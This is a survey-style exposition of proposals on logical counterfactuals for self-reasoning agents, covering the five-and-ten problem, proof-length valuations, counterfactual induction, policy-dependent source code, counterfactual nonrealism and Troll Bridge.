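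Eisenstat's programs, in which the $10 bill pays out only if PA is consistent, refute the conjecture itself. PA proves that taking the bill yields 0 and does not prove the opposite. The conjecture therefore implies that taking the bill would yield 0 and, as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* points out, that PA would be inconsistent as a consequence. A stricter reading of "much shorter" doesn't help much. In the version that limits the agent's search to proofs of length *n*, the length of the proof of the wrong conditional grows only like log *n*, while all competing proofs are longer than *n*.

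Eisenstat considered the defence that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, but found it unconvincing. According to this defence, the bill would pay 10 from the point of view of people, who know that PA is consistent, but not from that of PA, which cannot prove its own consistency. That limitation would explain why PA gave no value for the bill, but not why it gives a definite value that is wrong.

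According to *Troll Bridge*, the puzzle began as an argument against counterfactuals based on proof length. These generalize the chicken rule, which prevents PA from proving that the agent won't take a given action. The proof-length conjecture requires only that any such proof be long.

### Implications that run both ways

PA's proof about the $10 bill runs backwards, from the action to the proof search that caused it. The conjecture allows this because an implication has no causal direction. *Provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015), which grew out of the same workshop, formalizes the difference between provable implication and causal consequence. It counts *y* as a consequence of *x* whenever PA proves *x* → *y*, whatever the length of the proof, and checks this definition against three axioms that Galles and Pearl gave in 1998 for interventions in causal models.

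Two of the axioms hold. Every supposition is a consequence of itself, and if *w* is a consequence of *x*, adding *w* to the supposition leaves the other consequences of *x* unchanged. The third, *reversibility*, can fail. It requires that if *x* and *w* together give *y*, and *x* and *y* together give *w*, then *x* alone gives *y*. Let *y* be "A() returns 10" and *w* be "B() returns 10", where the two programs provably agree and both return 5, and let *x* be an unrelated truth of arithmetic. Then *y* and *w* each give the other, but *x* alone gives neither. The conclusion follows from the two premises only if PA also proves that *x* implies at least one of *y* and *w*.

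A reader of the post suggests that this failure may be desirable, since a causal loop can have several stable states. For example, two programs that must agree could both return 5 or both return 10. But an agent that wants to know what its own output brings about still needs a direction of influence, which provable implication doesn't supply.

### A revised conjecture and a second counterexample

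*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* replaces the comparison of two lengths with a number. Let *d*ₛ(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms *S*. The valuation of φ is

$$\nu_S(\varphi)=\frac{d_S(\neg\varphi)}{d_S(\neg\varphi)+d_S(\varphi)}$$

An inconsistent *S* proves both φ and its negation. The valuation is then close to 1 if φ has a much shorter proof than its negation.

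The revision also strengthens the axioms. In Eisenstat's example, let *S* be PA together with "PA is consistent" and "A() returns 10". Proving from the text of U() that the payoff is 10 now takes, say, 20 lines. Proving that the payoff is not 10 requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and takes, say, 980 lines in all. The valuation of "U() returns 10" is then 980/(980 + 20) = 0.98, which is the intuitive answer. The revised conjecture is that once *S* contains enough axioms of this kind (PA is consistent, PA with that axiom is consistent, and so on), the payoffs with high valuations are the correct ones.

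If the shortest contradiction in *S* has length *N*, every valuation lies between 1/(*N* + 2) and (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). A contradiction of length 2 keeps all valuations between ¼ and ¾. The bound fits the fact that mathematicians can say much about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. It fits the history of set theory less well, because Russell's paradox follows quickly from the early axioms, yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly with them until somebody noticed it. A commenter suggests measuring how long a particular reasoner takes to reach a contradiction, instead of the length of the shortest one.

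Another comment raises the practical problem that learning a true theorem can change the agent's valuations. Mathematicians speed up their work by treating important theorems as new starting points. If the agent did the same by adding Gödel's theorem to its axioms, the 980-line proof might shrink to 30 lines, and the valuation would fall from 0.98 to 0.6.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version, which assumes that PA is sound instead of merely consistent, and the post now carries a note that its conjecture fails. Take a statement *X* that has nothing to do with the agent and has no short proof or refutation. The programs, with the actions relabelled as the two bills, are:

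```
U():
    if A() = 10 and X is true:  return 10
    if A() = 10 and X is false: return 0
    return 5

A():
    if PA has a short proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10": return 10
    else:                                             return 5
```

The agent finds no such proof and takes the $5. Suppose it takes the $10 instead. Its search must then have succeeded, so PA proves that the bill pays 10, and since PA is sound, the bill does pay 10. This argument is short and works even if *X* is false and the bill would really pay nothing. The opposite conclusion has no comparably short proof, since such a proof would settle *X*.

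A commenter at first defended the result, arguing that if the agent had taken the bill, there would have been a short proof about *X*, so *X* would have been true. The commenter then noticed that reasoning back from an action to the mathematics behind it had broken the original conjecture, but still preferred proof length to the alternatives. One alternative, replacing the agent's code with a fixed action, ignores other programs whose choices depend on the same mathematical facts. The commenter thought an agent has to reason backwards at least a short way to cover those programs, but how far it should go remains an open question.

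The method also guarantees little on Newcomblike problems with a weak predictor. Suppose the predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it can prove, in fewer than some number of steps, that the agent will take that box alone. The agent could take one box and still get nothing, because the predictor may not find a proof within the limit. One participant guessed that, supposing the agent takes one box, "it gets the million" and "it gets nothing" would each have a valuation of about a half.

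### Which proofs are short depends on the rules

Two proof systems can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths, so a restriction based on proof length depends on the choice of system. Garrabrant tries to avoid this dependence in *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*. His procedure starts with a theory that contains only the supposition φ. It then draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and adds each sentence that is both true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the finished theory implies ψ.

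Suppose A() returns 5, and let φ be "A() returns 10". If the procedure accepts the rule "U() returns whatever A() returns" before it accepts "U() returns 5", the payoff under φ is 10. If it accepts "U() returns 5" first, the payoff under φ stays at 5 and the procedure must reject the rule. If the rule comes first three times in four, the expected payoff of taking the $10 bill is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75, still more than the $5.

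Garrabrant proves that these numbers obey the laws of probability. He hopes that ψ will usually be likely when φ → ψ has a simple proof, because the simple truths the proof needs will tend to come up before ψ does. He warns that his intuitions about this may be very wrong. The procedure has to recognize every truth of arithmetic, which no program can do. He suggests using PA in place of the truths to get something a program could approximate.

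A related idea assigns each statement a time equal to the length of its shortest proof and lets statements influence only later ones. A critic observes that the scheme would probably work as well if every fact of the form *a* + *b* = *c* came one step later, so the order seems to reflect how some agent learns theorems rather than a feature of mathematics. Eisenstat finds it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. But he also sees a difficulty with basing the order on what an agent knows, because in some problems an agent must suppose the opposite of something it has already learned.

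### Counterfactual induction

*Counterfactual induction*, a proposal from 2019, builds proof length into a logical inductor, the market that sets prices for mathematical sentences. Its proposer objects to the market's ordinary conditional probabilities for two reasons. First, once "the agent takes the $10" has a tiny price, traders can distort the probabilities conditional on it very cheaply, which is the problem with unlikely actions that Garrabrant's rich trader exploits. Second, people don't seem to divide one probability by another when they consider a hypothetical. Asked what a shortage of lumber in Estonia would do to the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and think about pencils, without first estimating the probability that the shortage and the price change both happen.

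The proposal therefore gives each sentence a value on a supposition directly, with no division by the probability of the supposition. Let *S* be a finite set of assumptions, possibly inconsistent. A natural first attempt is

$$V_S(\varphi)=\frac{\text{length of the shortest refutation of }S\text{ with }\varphi}{\text{length of the shortest refutation of }S}$$

If a short proof shows that φ contradicts the assumptions, the value of φ is near 0. If φ is unrelated to the assumptions, neither φ nor ¬φ shortens the refutation, so both get the value 1, although their values should add up to 1. The ratio is undefined when neither *S* nor *S* with φ has a refutation.

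The proposer keeps the ratio only as an upper limit. A *valuation* is any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 that meets five conditions:

1. The value of φ is no higher than the ratio. (The denominator is the shortest refutation of *S* with the help of any one statement that follows from *S* by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.)
2. Sentences that are equivalent given *S*, by that same simple logic, have equal values.
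3. The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
4. The assumptions in *S* have value 1.
5. The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The reason for condition 5 is that a refutation of "φ or ψ" can consist of a refutation of φ followed by a refutation of ψ, so its length should be at most the sum of theirs. Ordinary probability follows a stronger law, *additivity*, which says that if φ and ψ can't both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" must equal the sum of their probabilities. Valuations don't have to satisfy additivity except where φ and ψ are each other's negations.

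To apply the five conditions to the two bills, let *S* contain the text of both programs, some arithmetic, and "A() returns 10". Suppose A() returns 5, the shortest refutation of *S* has 1,000 symbols because it has to trace A()'s execution, and no extra statement allowed by condition 1 shortens it. Adding "U() does not return 10" to *S* leads to a contradiction with the payoff rule within 40 symbols, so that statement has a value of at most 40/1,000 = 0.04. By condition 3, "U() returns 10" has a value of at least 0.96. The untaken bill therefore has a defined value close to the right one, even though "A() returns 10" is impossible and the agent may be certain that it is false.

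The values of the sentences about each payoff need not add up to 1. For example, "U() returns 10" could have the value 0.96 while "U() returns 5" and "U() returns 0" each have 0.04, a total of 1.04. Multiplying each payoff by its value and adding the results would then not give a proper average. The logical inductor's formula for expectations avoids this by adding up the prices of sentences like "the payoff is more than *x*". In this example, the price is 0.96 for every *x* from 0 up to 10, so the bill is worth 9.6.

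Trading can't always restore additivity. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and the valuation gives ½ to each event, each pair and each set of three. This satisfies conditions 3 and 5. If the market's prices form an ordinary probability distribution, the prices of the four single events add up to $1. A trader who buys one share in each pays $1 for shares with a total value of $2, and can repeat this every day. The market can prevent this only if its prices also violate additivity.

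The proposer is fairly sure that a suitable valuation exists for every *S* that isn't contradictory by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but claims to have an argument only for conditions 1 to 4. When the definition appeared, it was not known whether condition 5 is always compatible with the others, and the proposer asked readers for counterexamples or for rules about counting proof length that would make it compatible. Valuations can also give a specific claim a higher value than a more general claim that follows from it, because the general one may be easier to refute. The proposer says one can build the market's prices to avoid this.

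The conditions constrain little when an agent's output is easy to work out. If A() is just "return 5", then *S* might have a refutation of 40 symbols, and the ratio for "U() does not return 10" becomes 40/40. The upper limit is then 1, which excludes nothing, so the bill may have any value.

### Removing the inferences that lead to contradiction

Counting steps leaves the contradiction in place. Other proposals change which inferences are allowed. Więckowski's *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (2025) develops rules for reasoning from counterfactual assumptions, where the use of an assumption depends on its factual status. On this approach, a counterfactual gets its meaning from the rules of inference, without possible worlds.

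Donald Hobson's series *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* starts by representing logic as a graph. Every statement is a point, and a link joins two statements if a single rule turns one into the other. For instance, one rule makes "X and Y" equivalent to "Y and X", and another makes X equivalent to "X and X". Because every rule is an equivalence, links can be followed in either direction. A proof of a statement is a path to it from "true", and a refutation is a path from it to "false".

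Inferring Y from X and "if X, then Y" becomes a path of ten links from "X and (if X, then Y)" to "X and Y". So in the five-and-ten problem, "A() returns 10", combined with the payoff rule, is close to "A() returns 10 and U() returns 10". But once the maze includes arithmetic, a path also leads from "A() returns 10" to "false", and from there to "false and U() returns 0". Explosion still holds in the sense that all refutable statements are connected. The maze gives the agent a distance between statements, but the agent still needs a rule for turning distances into values.

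A later proposal uses the same maze but cuts some of its links, in imitation of Pearl's deletion of the arrows into a node. Cutting the links to a single statement would achieve nothing, because the same proofs could run through its double negation. The proposal therefore works with a set:

- Pick a provable statement *e*, such as "U() returns 5".
- Choose a set *C*, not containing *e*, that every proof of *e* has to pass through, with no members to spare.
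- Find everything provable without passing through *C*, and disable the inferences that lead from there into *C* or the negations of its members.
- Declare each member of *C* true or false, as the supposition requires, and see whether *e* or its negation follows.

Suppose *C* contains "A() returns 5" and whatever else is needed to block the other routes. Cutting the links then prevents the agent from inferring A()'s output from its run. If the agent declares that A() does not return 5, and still knows that A() returns 5 or 10, it can derive U() = 10 from the payoff rule. However long the agent thinks, it can no longer contradict this declaration by proving that A() really returns 5.

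That would be an advantage over proof length, which fails as soon as the agent thinks for long enough or the contradiction is only a few steps away. But many sets *C* block every proof of "U() returns 5", and some of them cut the payoff rule instead of the run of A(). The proposer has no method for finding the right set from a supposition, and suspects that the supposition alone may not determine it. Once again, choosing *C* means deciding where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins. A critic in the discussion makes a more superficial objection to the effort to avoid inferences with several premises. One could allow links that join more than two points, or combine the premises into one statement, as Hobson's maze already does.

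### Reasoning about a replacement

The remaining proposal repairs Demski and Garrabrant's proof-searching agent by changing the sentences it tries to prove. The world becomes a program that takes an agent as its input, and the agent asks what that program returns for other agents:

```
U(agent): return agent()

A():
    for a long time, look for proofs of
        "U(always-5) = x and U(always-10) = y"
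        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y: return 5
    else:                    return 10
```

In the full version, the replacement makes the fixed choice in one labelled situation and otherwise behaves like the agent. If the agent has only one choice to make, the replacement is a constant program.

The Löbian argument for taking the $5 depended on a sentence that the agent's choice would make true. But taking the $5 does not make "U(always-10) = 0" true. PA proves that U(always-10) is 10, so if PA is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. It takes the $10 and assigns both bills their correct values.

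A commenter agrees that this works but says the replacement is Pearl's intervention in another form, which in effect makes the agent a causal decision theorist. The agent may then fail on problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. The proposer replies that the aim was only to let an agent that reasons about itself make very simple decisions, and that the same construction could be used with other decision theories.

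The repair also has the same weakness as replacing A() with a constant in the text of U(). If U() calls an equivalent program B() instead of A(), the agent finds no difference between the bills and takes the $10 only because that is its default.

The proposer concedes that the agent fails in a prisoner's dilemma where both players can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. Both replacements are constant programs, which don't respond to the opponent, so the opponent defects against them. The agent concludes that it will face defection whatever it does, and defects. The proposer accepts this failure as a consequence of treating a choice that an agent reliably makes as if it were a commitment made in advance.

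## Accounts that avoid the impossible supposition

An agent can work out what U(always-10) returns without supposing anything impossible, because always-10 does return 10. The agent has replaced the question "what if my program returned 10?" with a question about a different program. Some writers think that "what if I took the $10?" was always a question about a different program. Others either deny that the question needs a true answer or would have the agent answer it using a model simple enough to leave out the agent's own code.

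### This function, or whichever function I run

Suppose 7 wins a lottery. "If the winning number had been even" can mean "if 7 had been even", which is impossible, or "if an even number had won", which could easily have happened. Kocurek's two readings of "my decision algorithm" differ in the same way. On the *de re* reading, the phrase means the function the agent actually runs, and if that function returns 5, it cannot return 10. On the *de dicto* reading, it means whichever function the agent runs, so the output could have been 10 if the agent had run a different function.

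On the de dicto reading, the untaken $10 is worth 10, provided the agent also describes the table de dicto, as paying out according to whatever program the agent runs. The agent can't use the text of U() as that description, because U() calls A(), and A() returns 5 whoever is standing at the table.

Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading is enough to produce the verdicts that defenders of functional decision theory want, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus. This reading also lets an agent's expected utilities reflect any uncertainty about which algorithm it uses.

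The two readings coincide under an assumption that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. Write δ for the function the agent actually runs, δ̂ for whichever function it runs in the situation under consideration, and *P*(*X* ‖ *Y*) for the probability of *X* on the counterfactual supposition that *Y*. The assumption is

$$P(\hat\delta=\delta\ \|\ \hat\delta\text{ selects }a)=P(\hat\delta=\delta\ \|\ \delta\text{ selects }a)=1$$

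Whichever way the agent supposes that its algorithm selects *a*, it remains certain that it would be running the function it actually runs.

The readings then coincide. Under the de dicto supposition that δ̂ selects *a*, the agent is certain that δ̂ selects *a* and, by Robustness, that δ̂ is δ. It is therefore certain that δ selects *a*, which is the de re supposition. The same reasoning leads from the de re supposition to the de dicto one. Kocurek also assumes that two suppositions have the same consequences if each makes the other certain. Every payoff then has the same probability on both readings, and the agent is supposing an impossibility whichever reading it intended.

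Kocurek thinks people rarely satisfy Robustness. Someone might satisfy it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she would use it whatever it recommended. He finds it a more reasonable assumption for a program that can read its own source code. Defenders of functional decision theory often discuss what the theory itself recommends, which suggests to him that they have in mind agents who know that the theory is their algorithm.

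Knowing its own source code does not by itself prevent a program from supposing that it acts differently. A gambler who saw 7 win is certain that 7 won, but she gives up that certainty when she supposes that an even number won. A program could likewise give up its certainty about its code when it supposes that it takes an action the code rules out.

### Different code, different programmers

Jessica Taylor proposes one such account, *policy-dependent source code*, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. A *policy* is a function from everything an agent might observe to an action. The same code can't produce two policies, so an agent with a different policy has different code. The robot read its code, A, and took action X. If it had taken Y instead, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have read B. The contradiction arises only if the action changes while what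 the robot saw stays the same.

This approach gives up the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it did earlier. What the robot reads as its code now depends on what it would do afterwards. But the agent never has to suppose a contradiction. A proof that it will take the $5 relies on the fact that A returns 5, and when the agent considers taking the $10, it no longer supposes that it runs A. The proof therefore does not stop it from valuing the $10 bill at 10, and Taylor concludes that such an agent does not need the chicken rule.

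Taylor accepts that the change spreads backwards in time. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so they would have been different in some way, and so on back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events. Keeping history the same and changing the robot only at the last moment would prevent this, but in a deterministic world that would break a physical law. In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Taylor imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a broken physical law. The demon should make no difference to anybody, since no law is ever broken. But an agent that supposes a law is broken whenever it considers an alternative would conclude that every alternative ends the universe.

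Letting the change spread backwards also creates a problem, because the action becomes evidence about what kind of program the agent is and what kind of world produced it. Demski raises this in his exchange with Taylor. Suppose an agent has faced the two bills many times and has always found that the $10 pays more. To value the $5, it has to imagine a program that would still take the $5 after all that experience. Such a program may be most likely to exist in a world very unlike ours. Suppose, for illustration, the agent sees a 10 per cent chance that such a program comes from a world where the $5 bill carries a bonus and pays $100. The agent then values the $5 bill at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 dollars and takes it over the $10.

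Demski suspects that experience might never correct this. He imagines programs with exceptions, in which program number *N* takes the worse option once at least *N* rounds have passed and it has taken that option in no more than one round in *N*. If a tenth of the worlds that would produce such programs are far richer than the real one, the agent will have encountered a program from a rich world by about *N* = 10. Whenever the agent has taken the better option in more than 90 per cent of rounds, it is behaving as that program would before its exception, and the worse option starts to look attractive again. Demski admits that he is guessing how such an agent would reason.

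Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If a program built to maximize money takes the $5, then either taking the $5 maximizes money, or the program was maximizing something else, or it was not a maximizer at all. She finds the first possibility the hardest to imagine, and a logical counterfactual requires it. That may be right, but it does not answer Demski's complaint that the wealth of some strange world has no bearing on the choice between these two bills, however easy that world is to imagine. Taylor grants that her account resembles evidential decision theory, and that the exception programs raise much the same problem as the Smoking Lesion.

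She also concedes that the account does not determine which other program to imagine. The candidate that changes the world least is a copy of A with one special case added, which makes it return 10 at this table. But Taylor calls special cases a "stupid" way to run the counterfactual, and a troll that punishes crossing for dumb reasons could punish an agent that crosses because of a special case. She does not regard the theory as worked out, but she prefers it to logical counterfactuals because no contradiction prevents anyone from working it out.

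### No fact about the untaken action

Taylor's other alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before the agent decides, it is uncertain which bill it will take, and it can use that uncertainty to choose. It considers what it can infer from "I take the $5" and from "I take the $10", then picks the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility, as proof-based UDT does.

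Taylor develops the rule in *Subjective Implication Decision Theory in Critical Agentialism*, where an agent believes that it runs on a certain computer C. With the two bills it reasons as follows:

1. If I choose the $10, C chooses the $10, because whatever I do, C does.
2. If C chooses the $10, the robot's hand will hold the $10 bill within a few moments.
3. So if I choose the $10, I get $10.

The same steps give $5 for the other bill, so the agent takes the $10. The agent needs only beliefs that it could test by acting on them, not facts about what a fixed program would have done.

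The rule also handles copies. Suppose a second computer starts in the same state as C and works in the same way. The agent gets 10 if the second computer cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. The agent infers that if it cooperates, both computers cooperate and it gets 10, and that if it defects, both defect and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates. It only draws conclusions from "I cooperate" and, unlike a causal or functional decision theorist, does not intervene on anything in a model.

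These conditionals stop being useful once the agent knows what it did. If it knows that it took the $5, then "if I took the $10, I got nothing" is also true, but only vacuously, because anything follows from a contradiction. Somebody who ran the agent's code in advance is already in that position while the agent is still deciding. Taylor calls the result a sort of relativism and considers it the view's main problem, since one agent can hardly judge another's choice when the two know different things. This is a serious loss in the five-and-ten problem, where we want to say that an agent that took the $5 made a mistake because the $10 would have paid more. A nonrealist who knows what the agent did cannot truly say this.

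The rule also doesn't protect the agent from spurious values. If the agent becomes certain too early that it will take the $5, it can infer anything about the $10. Taylor acknowledged this in a note added to her post and proposed the chicken rule as the remedy, but she agrees with Demski that the chicken rule causes problems at Troll Bridge.

Taylor's agent has another drawback, which appears in a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 10 = $499,995. After seeing heads, Taylor's agent infers that paying means losing $10 and refusing means losing nothing, so it refuses, even though it would have chosen the policy of paying before the toss. Taylor suspects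 that a solution would have to question the idea of an agent with a single line of observations and actions.

A more recent argument supports the nonrealist's reluctance to assign values to what can't happen. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) proposes a condition called *austerity*, under which a theory should not force an agent to rank things she is certain will not happen. Leonard Savage's 1954 framework fails this condition because it treats an act as a function from states of the world to consequences and requires preferences over every such function. An agent therefore has to rank "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't", though she believes no act of hers could have that effect. Savage's framework also assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts. Jeffrey's theory, in Ethan Bolker's mathematical form, puts acts and everything else into one set of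 propositions and gives each a probability above zero, so the set excludes propositions the agent is certain are false.

An agent of this kind never divides by zero, because if it is certain that it will take the $5, it does not have to evaluate "I take the $10." Levi similarly removed the need for a value by denying that an act the agent has ruled out is an option. The proposal does not help an agent that has become certain that it will take the wrong bill, and its defenders do not claim that it solves every problem facing agents who are part of their world.

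In 2020 Taylor had just switched from nonrealism to policy-dependent source code. After later modeling the two bills in linear logic, she leaned back towards nonrealism, though not confidently. By then she also worried that policy-dependent source code requires many deterministic universes when one would be enough.

### Values that only experience can refute

Demski's proposal of 2021 keeps values for untaken actions but stops looking for the correct ones. He compares them to probabilities. The laws of probability do not determine how likely rain is. They only exclude certain combinations of beliefs, and two people can disagree about the weather without either being incoherent. Demski, who credits the idea to Eisenstat, treats beliefs about what an action would bring in the same way. Write *C*(*X* | *Y*) for "if *Y* were so, *X* would be so". In the most permissive version, such beliefs have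 to obey little more than

$$\big(C(X\mid Y)\ \&\ Y\big)\rightarrow X$$

Suppose the agent believes that it would get $10 by taking the $10 bill. If it takes the bill and does not get $10, it has refuted that belief. Nothing similar constrains its beliefs about actions it does not take.

This is enough to stop the Troll Bridge proof, which relies on the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent will not cross unless something has gone wrong". In the discussion under *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Demski says that an agent with basic beliefs about consequences can reject that inference. Suppose an agent values crossing at 10 and has no chicken rule, and PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent still values crossing at 10, so it crosses. The troll does not punish crossing because it looks good, so the bridge holds and the agent gets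 10. The supposed proof therefore does not make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem cannot be used to derive that conclusion. If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof and keeps crossing safely.

One could redesign the troll to blow up the bridge whenever the values the agent assigns to actions differ from what it has proved. Demski answers that this troll would punish anybody who did not already accept that way of evaluating actions. Staying off the bridge would then be the right choice, and there would be no puzzle.

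In the five-and-ten problem, the permissive version allows the agent to take the $10 but does not guarantee that it will. An agent that values the $5 at 5 and the $10 at 0 can take the $5 forever without violating the axiom. To avoid the disasters that forced exploration can bring, Demski relies on experiments that the agent considers worthwhile. For example, an agent with 100 rounds left might believe there is a 2 per cent chance that the $10 bill pays $10 every time, and a 98 per cent chance that it pays nothing. Trying the bill once costs $5 if it pays nothing, and gains $5 in each of the 100 rounds if it pays. The expected gain is 0.02 × 500 − 0.98 × 5 = $5.10, so the agent tries it. The agent would not try it with only one round left, or if it were certain that the bill pays nothing.

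Demski thinks the permissive version is wrong because of how it learns in Newcomb's problem. Put $1 in the open box and $10 in the closed one if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Two sets of beliefs compete:

| Belief | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is fixed whatever I do | 10*p* | 1 + 10*p* |
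| The prediction matches what I do | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, *p* is 0 and both rows give 1 for taking both. It gets $1, which confirms both rows. If it ever takes one box, it gets $10, and an agent that mostly believes the first row concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both, a figure that nothing it sees can correct. The agent earns more if it believes the second row, but traders who bet on that row in a market of such beliefs would probably lose money, since the market would go on pricing the untaken option at 11.

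Demski therefore wants a more restrictive version, in which the values of actions come to match conditional expectations in situations the agent actually meets but may differ from them inside a hypothetical such as the troll's. This might be done by cancelling bets about actions the agent does not take, without letting a proof that crossing is bad force their price down. He has not constructed such a system, and he expects that it would still need a chicken rule. Cancelled bets also let Garrabrant's rich trader keep its wealth, so the agent would depend on its own curiosity to find out that the $10 is good. Demski mentions that a human supervisor might also correct the agent by telling it when its value for an untaken action looks badly wrong.

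A commenter objects that the agent has to ignore what it can prove. It would cross even if it had a proof that crossing yields −10, and a designer might well wonder how it would treat clear evidence elsewhere. Demski calls this the sacrifice he makes to solve the problem, and thinks any solution must make a similar one. He adds that the agent's value for crossing would be "wrong in logic" rather than wrong about the world, since the agent may have crossed many such bridges and been right each time, and because it crosses, it never finds the proof.

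The freedom to disregard proofs works well in the bridge case but less well with the two bills. The text of U() yields a short proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and an agent that values the bill at 0 should revise that value when it reads the proof. But it should ignore a proof that the bill pays nothing if that proof relies on the agent not taking it. Demski's axiom treats the two proofs alike, so a designer who wants the agent to learn from only the first still has to specify how they differ.

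### A model that leaves out the agent's workings

Ordinary language has two kinds of "if". Taylor illustrates them with "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which nearly everyone accepts, and "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which few accept. Chris Leong, the critic of the linear-logic proposal, blames spurious counterfactuals on using the logical "if" instead of the second kind.

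If that is the only problem, the agent doesn't need a theory of impossible suppositions. It can compare its options in a coarser model of the world, which treats "I take the $10", "my program returns 10" and "my programmers see nothing wrong with that" as a single unanalyzed fact. The model contains a table, two bills and a choice, but not the code of A(). The agent therefore can't derive from the model which bill it will take, and nothing in the model contradicts the supposition that it takes the other. It can still value the bills at $5 and $10. Agents that plan with simplified models do this automatically, and so do people. Someone who knows she will take the $10 can still say that the $5 bill was worth $5, because her model of the situation leaves out her neurons.

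Leong compares using such a model to rounding the numbers in a calculation to whole numbers for convenience. A person can round the numbers without believing that they are whole, and an agent can likewise reason as though several actions were open to it without believing that they are. This account explains better than the others how a reasoner can know its own choice and still assign a value to the alternative, because the knowledge and the value belong to different models.

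But someone has to decide what the model leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the agent defects if its model represents the two programs' moves as separate items and cooperates if its model merges them, though both models omit the code. If U() calls an equivalent program B(), the code is the only evidence that B() will do what the agent does, and a model without the code omits it. A model in which taking the $10 pays nothing is also just as coarse as one in which it pays $10. The agent can't choose between them by comparing their predictions, because as long as it takes the $5, both predict everything it sees.

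Leong suspects that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals count as valid. Taylor replies that convention determines the meaning of every word, and that the question is whether convention gives counterfactuals truth conditions. People who share a convention about what to hold fixed can leave it unspoken, but the designer of A() has to write it into the program.
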